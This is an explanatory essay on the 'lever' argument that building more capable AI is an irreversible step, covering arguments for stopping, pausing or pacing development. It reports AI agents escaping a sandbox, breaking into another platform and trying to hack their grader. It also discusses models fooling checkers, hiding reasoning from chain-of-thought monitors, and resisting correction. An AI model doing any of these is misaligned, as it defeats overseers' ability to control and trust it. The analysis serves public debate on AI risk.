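# Is building ever more capable AI an irreversible step with unpredictable consequences? The "lever" argument

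## What the lever argument claims

The lever argument is a case for caution in developing artificial intelligence (AI). It compares building or releasing a more capable AI system to pulling a lever. The lever is connected to something very large, nobody can say what will happen when it moves, and it cannot be moved back. Those who accept the comparison conclude that developers should hold off, or at least go more slowly, until someone can show how much harm the pull could do. How fast companies should make their AI systems more capable, and whether they should release a new system once it is finished, both depend on whether this conclusion is right.

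### The premises

In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. More capable AI has large effects on the world.
2. Nobody can bound those effects beforehand.
3. Nobody can undo some of them afterwards.
4. One should not take such a step without a bound on the harm or a very strong reason.
5. So developers should delay or slow the development or release of more capable AI.

Bounding an effect means showing, before acting, that the harm cannot exceed some stated size. This requires less knowledge than predicting the effect. An electrician who fits a fuse does not know which appliance will fail, or when, but does know roughly how much current can flow before the circuit breaks. Premise 2 claims that nothing comparable limits the harm from AI. Premise 3 concerns irreversible steps, meaning acts whose effects nobody can later undo without unacceptable harm or expense. A company can switch off a server,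 for example, but if hospitals and banks rely on its software, switching it off may do more damage than leaving it on.

The first premise has support from people who build AI as well as from people who fear it. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and also that it brings serious risks. One reason to expect large effects is that software is easy to copy. In *Eight Magic Lamps*, a set of short sketches, Richard Ngo (2023) imagines a million copies of one AI system running companies and advising political leaders, so that a small quirk in the original would have influence everywhere at once. The sketches open with Archimedes' remark about moving the world with a long enough lever, and Ngo uses the lever to mean a small push that moves a great weight.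 The lever argument adds that nobody can foresee the movement or reverse it.

Premise 3 is harder to establish in its extreme form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sorts the evidence into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, and finds the greatest uncertainty in the step to permanent outcomes. But the premise requires only a large effect that nobody can reverse without unacceptable sacrifice, not extinction, and smaller effects of this kind are familiar. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, describes digital actions whose legal, financial or reputational consequences spread through institutions and cannot be undone, even though the action itself took only a few keystrokes. These small cases do not settle whether AI produces irreversible effects on a far larger scale.

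The fourth premise is the only one about what people ought to do, and much of the argument depends on it. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for a related principle, that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in 1979 with a "heuristics of fear", which gives disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when the consequences are irreversible. Economists have a more measured version called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. None of these is quite premise 4, because a person can take a risk very seriously, spend heavily on studying it, and still go ahead.

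Premise 4 also allows two exceptions, a bound or a very strong reason, and the conclusion follows only if neither applies. Someone who accepts the first three premises may still favor building AI because sick people cannot wait for its benefits, or because a worse government would build it first. Amodei gives both as reasons not to simply abstain from building it.

Proponents often put the argument in terms of dice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers a society in a "state of vulnerability", where some catalyst, such as a malfunction in an advanced AI system, could lead to loss of control. It concludes that every deployment is "a roll of the dice" unless the probability of a catalyst is zero. If each deployment carries an independent probability *p* of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in *n* deployments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, that probability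 is about 63 percent over a hundred deployments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. By the formula, if developers halved the risk with each deployment, starting from the same 1 percent, the total would stay below 2 percent however many deployments followed. A defender of the lever argument will answer that nobody can know the risk is halving without a way to measure it, and that, by premise 2, no such way exists.

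### Where the harm might come from

None of the five steps mentions hostile machines. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), Anthony Aguirre argues against building AI that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks, and he gives ten examples of risk before turning to loss of control. Several involve only people and firms behaving as they already do. Companies could automate jobs faster than workers can adjust, terrorists could get help with biological or cyber weapons, a few private businesses could gather more power than nation states, and false or manipulative media could crowd out other media. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar list, in which AI takeover is one entry. Others include value lock-in (the freezing of one set of values into lasting institutions) and "unknown unknowns".

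Harm may also come from many systems together when no single one has gone wrong. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, make room for this with a concept they call prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
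- No group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try.

The second condition is premise 3 in its strongest form. Critch and Krueger deliberately do not require the technology to be generally intelligent. A virus can kill a far more complex animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and they argue that fast-replicating AI could similarly overwhelm human institutions. The technology might also be many separate programs with different owners, whose combined behavior nobody chose.

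*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, a short online essay, gives an even simpler version of the reasoning: AI is likely to bring astoundingly rapid change to every part of life, and rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful parties want different things, so the result may be very bad for people. The essay does not assume a particular source of danger or estimate how likely it is.

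Other arguments do predict a particular catastrophe. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that systems far beyond it will probably follow quickly, and that building such systems with the wrong goals would be lethal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise warns that sufficiently advanced AI might get around any control mechanism, which would leave humanity one chance to get the AI's goals right. A critic can challenge such an argument by disputing a single step. One reader objected in a comment on *The Problem* that the essay relies on very fast progress, and that slower progress would weaken its conclusion.

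The lever argument survives that objection because it does not rely on the link. It also claims less, since it gives no probability of disaster and does not identify which safeguard an engineer should build. Ignorance does not show that a danger exists, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that gaps in testing justify more testing but do not demonstrate a hidden capability. If the lever argument works, it is because premise 4 makes ignorance itself a reason for restraint.

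### What counts as pulling the lever

In this debate, capability means what an AI system can do when someone sets it a task, whether or not anyone has tested for it. Propensity is what the system tends to do. A model may be able to write a computer virus but almost never do so. Developers increase capability mainly through training, in which computers adjust the numbers inside a model, called weights, until it performs well on enormous quantities of text and other tasks. Aguirre estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model of 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

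Training by itself changes little in the outside world. It leaves the developer with a file. But the file makes the later steps possible, and someone could steal it.

The next step is often internal deployment, in which the developer uses its own model, with real powers to act, before or without offering it to anyone else. The model may write software for the company or run its experiments. Outsiders may not know this has begun. Release means giving access to people outside the developer, from a few chosen partners up to everyone. Usually the model stays on computers the developer controls and customers send it requests, so the developer can still change the model or cut off a user.

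Publishing the weights removes that control. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy, run and alter the model, and Aguirre notes that further training can strip out the developer's safety measures. The four acts differ considerably in how reversible they are, so an argument against one, such as publishing weights, does not necessarily apply to the others, such as training a model.

There may also be no identifiable moment when the lever is pulled. Critch and Krueger count it as a "deployment event" when a system already in use becomes prepotent, because the loss of control from then on may be the same as if the system had started out that way. New tools or more users might make an existing system prepotent without any launch for a regulator to examine. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes that safety work should aim to keep irreversible power behind layered technical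 and procedural barriers, since proving a model correct in every situation becomes less and less feasible. On that approach, the critical act is handing over authority, and a developer could build a very capable model without doing that.

The more dramatic versions of the argument also involve superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. Aguirre describes an early form of this loop in 2023, when AI systems helped people write code, design chips and train other AI systems, but humans still drove most of the process. As AI takes over more of the work, each round may go faster. If so, one decision to proceed could set off further steps that no person separately approved. The lever argument does not depend on this happening,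 but premises 2 and 3 would be much easier to defend if it did.

### From Turing to 2026

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He predicted that machine thinking, once started, would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He said little about how this would happen.

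*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that being able to switch a machine off may not be enough to control it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), began with programs that played checkers. They adjusted their strategy from the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Their makers had therefore already lost fully effective control over how they played. Wiener then observed that human control works by feedback. A driver steers by seeing where the car is going, and if that information arrives too late, a working brake doesn't help. Similarly, when a machine acts faster than people can understand it, its owners may not know that they should switch it off until it is too late.

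Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped months earlier. He concluded that people should be very sure of the purpose they give a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". He also rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

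Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that it can produce nothing people haven't put into it, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. The point about will is fair, but it doesn't answer Wiener's example of a bottle factory, which has no will either. His argument requires only a badly stated purpose and a machine that acts too fast for people to correct it.

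Wiener wrote mostly about a machine and its operator. Aguirre's 2023 essay applies the same idea to humanity, which "may irreversibly cross a threshold" by creating AI superior to humans. In Aguirre's account, competition between companies drives the process, so it could continue even if many of those involved would prefer to stop.

In 2023, Aguirre wrote that no neural network reasoned reliably through many formal steps. As of December 2026, that is no longer true. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI models could barely produce a working line of code four years earlier but now wrote most of the software at the leading AI developers, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Some systems now carry out long sequences of actions with software tools, though success in one setting still does not guarantee reliability in another. In September 2026,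 Amodei said progress had been "drastically fast" since about the summer and called for a slower pace. That month, researcher Jacob Coxon quit in alarm after three years at Anthropic. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw Coxon's warnings on social media.

People who take the lever argument seriously enough to answer it give three main responses. One is to stop until someone can bound the effects; *The Problem* asks for no superintelligence at least until scientists agree that building it would not destroy humanity. Another is to slow down and learn on the way, as Amodei proposes. The third is to build on, and its most extreme adherents want to "accelerate AI at all cost", in the description that Nicholas Carlini gives in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, because they expect wealth and medical cures and have seen no harm so far. Four questions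 divide these camps:

- How well can anyone predict the effects of a more capable system?
- Which steps can developers or governments take back?
- Is not knowing a reason to wait, given that waiting also has costs?
- Does one developer's restraint change anything if its rivals carry on?

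## The case for stopping until the effects can be bounded

People who hold this view want developers to stop making AI more capable, at least past some line, until someone can bound the harm from going further. They care about the line because they think nobody could correct a mistake made beyond it. Few of them object to AI itself, and Aguirre, for example, wants companies to keep building AI tools.

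### Why there might be no second try

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds one of the most pessimistic versions. In *The Problem*, its researchers give human extinction as the "expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

1. AI progress does not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals.
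3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building such a system with the wrong goals would be lethal.

Part of the case for step 1 is hardware. Modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A company can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. The MIRI researchers also point to the game of Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. Go is a favorable example, since chess programs took decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion. These games are therefore better evidence that AI can pass the human level than that it will do so suddenly, but step 1 requires only that it can.

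Pursuing a goal here means repeatedly choosing actions that lead to some outcome, and finding another route when one is blocked. It doesn't require feelings. Companies want systems that do this because a customer who hands over a month-long project wants the software to get around obstacles. But developers can't write a goal directly into a system through training. They can only reward behavior they can check. If they reward reports that look accurate, the system may learn either to be accurate or to satisfy whoever is checking, and both produce the same reports until the system can fool the checker.

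Step 4 relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore still resist correction. *The Problem* adds that many of the faults that matter in superintelligence don't appear in weaker systems, which would leave developers to solve them on the first attempt that counts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote more bluntly in an earlier list of obstacles for the institute that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". A critic can agree and still think that the lessons from years of work on weaker systems would carry over well enough for developers to get the first dangerous one right.

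Geoffrey Irving thinks they may carry over badly. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and calls for a pause now. The figure is rough because several basic debates remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train for.

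Irving explained why the evidence comes late in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. He expects a "phase shift" between systems at or below the human level and systems far above it, and all of the developers' data come from the lower side. As an example, he described Sparrow, a model his team at DeepMind trained in about 2022 to answer factual questions without saying racist things. It did this fairly well. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions inoffensively but readily produced racist poems. The team could see the problem by reading the poems, but people might not understand a superintelligent system's output well enough to notice a similar failure.

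Developers hope to close that gap by having AI systems help supervise stronger ones, for instance by debating each other in front of a human judge. Irving described experiments Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that the honest one could not find the flaw. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this.

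Sparrow was one rather weak model, and Irving grants that more capable models may generalize better. He and Amodei already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected that a model trained on good behavior would keep behaving well as it grew. Neither has data on models beyond human level. This lack of data supports Irving's claim that the debate will stay open, but it weakens the case for confident pessimism as much as for confident optimism.

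### Danger from AI that obeys

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that superintelligent AI would remain dangerous even if developers solved all of this and it did exactly what people asked, because the danger comes from the power it gives its users. His argument starts from the history of physics. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and computers, but also nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the understanding without making both the benefits and the weapons possible. A machine that understands nature far better than people do will find more beneficial technologies and more dangerous ones.

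The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technology not yet invented may be cheap, easy to make and able to end civilization. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one, but he discusses engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. Scientists who had been working toward mirror life publicly stopped after considering the danger. Today such projects require rare expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and enough sarin nerve gas to kill millions, yet its attacks killed dozens. Superintelligent AI could supply the competence the cult lacked.

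Nielsen thinks that making AI systems refuse dangerous requests won't work for long, because armies, open-source groups and companies disagree about what a model should refuse, and because removing the safeguards is cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open-weights model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that much research on making AI obedient speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. This matters for the lever argument because it means that proving an AI system obedient would not bound the harm.

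Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion by considering ordinary competition. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, which expands his 2023 essay, he describes a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive starts taking an AI system's advice, finds that it keeps turning out to be good, and ends up clicking "yes, go ahead". The company can then no more switch the system off than a modern economy could switch off the internet, even though nobody has seized control. Obedient AI would also alarm rival governments, which might attack a project rather than let another country finish it first.

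Aguirre suggests three questions for judging any feared effect. Would very capable AI make it possible, or possible on a new scale? Does someone stand to gain from causing it? Do existing institutions effectively prevent it? If the answers are yes, yes and no, he sees a serious problem. The questions are good for identifying effects that may warrant concern, such as mass unemployment and mass surveillance, but they don't show how large the harm would be or how quickly institutions might adapt.

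### Likely, or only not excluded

Some supporters of stopping think disaster is likely, while others say only that nobody can rule it out. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes one of each, both of whom endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

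Let *p* be the probability that some step ends in catastrophe, and let *t* be the highest probability anyone should tolerate. Scholz claims that *p* is well above *t*. The lever argument is that nobody can show *p* to be below *t*, which is much easier to defend. Suppose someone sets *t* at 2 percent and has a best guess of 1 percent for *p*, but admits that the guess could be wrong by a factor of twenty. That person does not think catastrophe is likely, but still cannot show that *p* is below *t*.

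Many experts are in roughly this position. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Critics said the framing tilted the answers toward alarm. The paper also quotes Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, who said that whether the probability is 5, 50 or 90 percent, it is plausible enough that people need to prepare. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. He notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

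The philosopher Huw Price, who proposed the slogan "big bang, low bar", complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget the principle behind it. But Christiano asks people only to prepare and Gowers asks them only to think hard, which falls short of stopping. To argue for stopping, someone has to specify *t* and say who must show that *p* is below it.

### How much risk, and who agreed to it

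In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, then imminent, to a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger, two family members and the driver. Any sensible passenger would decline. In his view, the release could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it put eight billion lives at stake instead of four, and there was no reliable estimate of the probability that they would be lost. OpenAI also did not ask the people it put at risk, as the driver did.

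He accepts some risk. People rightly cross the street even though doing so might conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a world war. He would not object to a release if the probability of disaster were 10⁻³⁰. At one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000, but he is reluctant to base a prohibition on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The claim that disaster "cannot be excluded" therefore has to mean that there is some positive reason for concern and no evidence strong enough to bring the probability down to a tolerable level. Irving and Nielsen give reasons for concern even for a reader who finds their conclusions too gloomy.

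The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter." Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but he puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and says the burden is on developers to show otherwise before they deploy. He also warns against accepting another 2 percent risk with every release. By the dice formula, 35 releases at 2 percent each would make extinction more likely than not. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each release would have to stay below about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. Nobody has a test that could distinguish a 0.06 percent risk from a 2 percent risk.

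Häggström finds that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't fit AI development. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no large engineering project could proceed, but without a veto, individuals can't opt out as patients can. He settles for democratic consent, meaning elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. He thinks developers would need this consent even if their plans succeeded, because success would upend every part of the labor market.

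Most earlier technologies would have failed this demanding standard, since the public never voted on the car or the internet. The argument is therefore strongest where the possible loss is permanent and shared by everyone. Lack of consent also counts against stopping, because people with fatal illnesses have not agreed to a delay.

### What they ask for

Aguirre wants to keep the "gates" closed to AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and superhuman. Companies could still build systems with one or two of these properties, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins very well and does nothing else. To enforce this, he proposes legal limits on the total computation used to train a model and on the rate at which the model computes when it runs. Computation is convenient to limit because it requires large numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. But it is only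 a stand-in for capability. As researchers find ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable systems, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

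The bill's definition of "superintelligence" covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers use the word for something far beyond that, and a prosecutor might argue that the definition covers models already on sale. The ban is also permanent, while the lever argument supports waiting only until someone can bound the harm. The pause is closer to the argument because it ends when a review process exists. Cappelletti reported in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won back control in the November elections.

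On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under a California law against unfair business practices. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Taken literally, such an order would block even a modest new model from these five but leave every other developer free to continue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

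Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. An executive's estimate doesn't prove that the danger is real, and a loss can be too big to insure and still have an upper limit. But after making these statements, the companies will find it difficult to tell a judge that the worry is absurd.

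The complaint opens with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and broke into another company's platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI found out only days later, which is the kind of late feedback Wiener described. The incident also began inside the company, so a rule covering only model releases would not have prevented it.

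### "No technology was ever shown safe first"

Critics object that no invention has ever passed the test this camp sets. People learned to use cars, electricity and aircraft safely by using them and fixing what went wrong, and seat belts became common only decades after cars did. The issue came up in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, argued against such a ban in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira. Nielsen himself concedes that for each case like asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame.

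Proponents of stopping begin their reply by disputing the history. Drug companies have to run trials before they sell a medicine, and regulators license nuclear reactors before anyone switches them on. Neither procedure proves that nothing will go wrong, but a drug trial starts with a few volunteers, so an unexpected side effect can hurt only a few people. This is the kind of bound the lever argument requires. Early cars had no trials, but a crash killed only the people nearby, and everyone else could still build a better car. Learning from failure works when somebody survives and has time to act. Nielsen doubts that there will always be time, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

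This answers the claim that the demand is unprecedented. The harder problem is that drug companies know what a trial looks like, while nobody has designed one for superintelligence. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks that examining a model's internal workings may reveal bad aims but that finding none "tells us little". Irving says that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that the planned methods of supervision would keep working as models grow stronger. So "stop until someone can bound the effects" might in practice mean stopping permanently. Häggström would answer that the burden is still on the developers, and that if they cannot even describe a convincing test, they have no grounds for saying the risk is small.

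Either side can use the July incident as evidence. The plaintiffs see it as proof that OpenAI had lost control of its own systems. But people also survived the failure, noticed it and could study it, which is how earlier technologies became safer. Those who expect such warnings to keep coming well before a disaster have reason to prefer slowing down to stopping.

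## The case for slowing down and learning on the way

People who favor slowing down accept much of the lever argument, but they think developers can move the lever a little at a time, and they want them to see what each movement does before making the next. Suppose that outside testers need four months to understand a new model, and that a company finishes a new model every two months. By the time the testers report on one model, the company has built two more, perhaps with the first one's help. For testing to keep up, the testers would have to work faster or the company would have to slow down.

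Slowing down and learning on the way relies on small steps having small effects. If Irving is right about a "phase shift" above the human level, developers might learn a lot from each step and still be unprepared for the one that triggers the shift. Supporters of slowing down therefore have to believe either that warnings will come first or that careful study can show where the shift will happen.

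### What the extra time is for

Supporters of slowing down expect the extra time to bring a better understanding of what AI systems do, better safeguards, and a chance for institutions to adapt. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people intend.

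OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that one of the company's safeguards is becoming less reliable. Many current models reason in words before they answer, and OpenAI monitors this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its aims. But Pachocki reports that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes researchers can fix this, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

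Institutions move more slowly than AI laboratories. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement in July 2026 calling for action on the economic effects of AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). "We are driving in the fog," said Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The economist Ajay Agrawal said societies should redesign their political and economic systems now rather than wait for the full transformation. Slower AI progress would give legislators more time to do this, but it might also make the work seem less urgent.

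Even if researchers could learn a great deal from current models, Pachocki argues against stopping to study them because progress on safety has usually been intertwined with progress on capability. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only once models could reason in words. This is learning by doing, or finding out about a technology by using more of it, as opposed to learning by waiting, in which researchers study what already exists. The example is good but slightly circular, since better reasoning also created some of the danger that the monitoring is meant to detect.

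Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is defense. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a "narrow window" in which to use the best models to secure critical systems. Amodei also wants to continue because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first.

Neither of them wants to go at full speed. Amodei's reasons are AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the July incident at OpenAI. The swarm of agents in that incident also tried to hack the program that was grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater capabilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.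 If this guess by one executive is even roughly right, developers have a year or less to learn from the July incident before a far worse one becomes possible.

The strength of the case for slowing down depends a lot on how fast AI would otherwise advance. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi traces many of the disagreements over a slowdown to this question. Someone who expects modest progress over the next five years has little reason to want to limit its pace.

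### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers wanted developers to spend the time agreeing on shared safety rules. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause quickly, but the companies continued training.

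Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a reasonable objection to a pause for technical research, but a weaker one to a pause that would have given legislators a head start, which Amodei's comparison with Treebeard suggests they needed.

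*Coordinated pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Schuett, proposes basing pauses on test results. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer would stop certain research. Other developers would then pause related work, and all of them would resume once adequate precautions were in place. A scheme like this avoids stopping harmless work, but it depends on the tests finding the dangerous capability before the model uses it.

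By 2026 the discussion had moved to the automation of AI research. Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement in June, and Amodei wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

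A copy of the signatures saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison puts the number at 1,324 and notes that Pachocki was among them. The signers wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A person could therefore sign without believing that a slowdown was necessary or ever would be.

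The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules, although the employees' statement called for an international effort.

Some news coverage treated this as a movement for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism". A pause is quite different from pacing, and the company leaders were asking for pacing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards,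 and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if needed. His position allows for a temporary halt, but he did not call for an industry-wide one.

Amodei was more explicit, writing a week later that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank regulators already work this way.
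2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while proposing laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) first describes the delay as holding off a release, but then explains that Anthropic had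 postponed pretraining, the first stage of building the model. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can still use the finished model internally.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not want the industry to regulate itself. When Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present position would suit the leader. Outside evaluators would help people check whether a company is keeping its promises, but someone still has to decide what those promises should be.

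### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific way to control the pace. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human capabilities grew.

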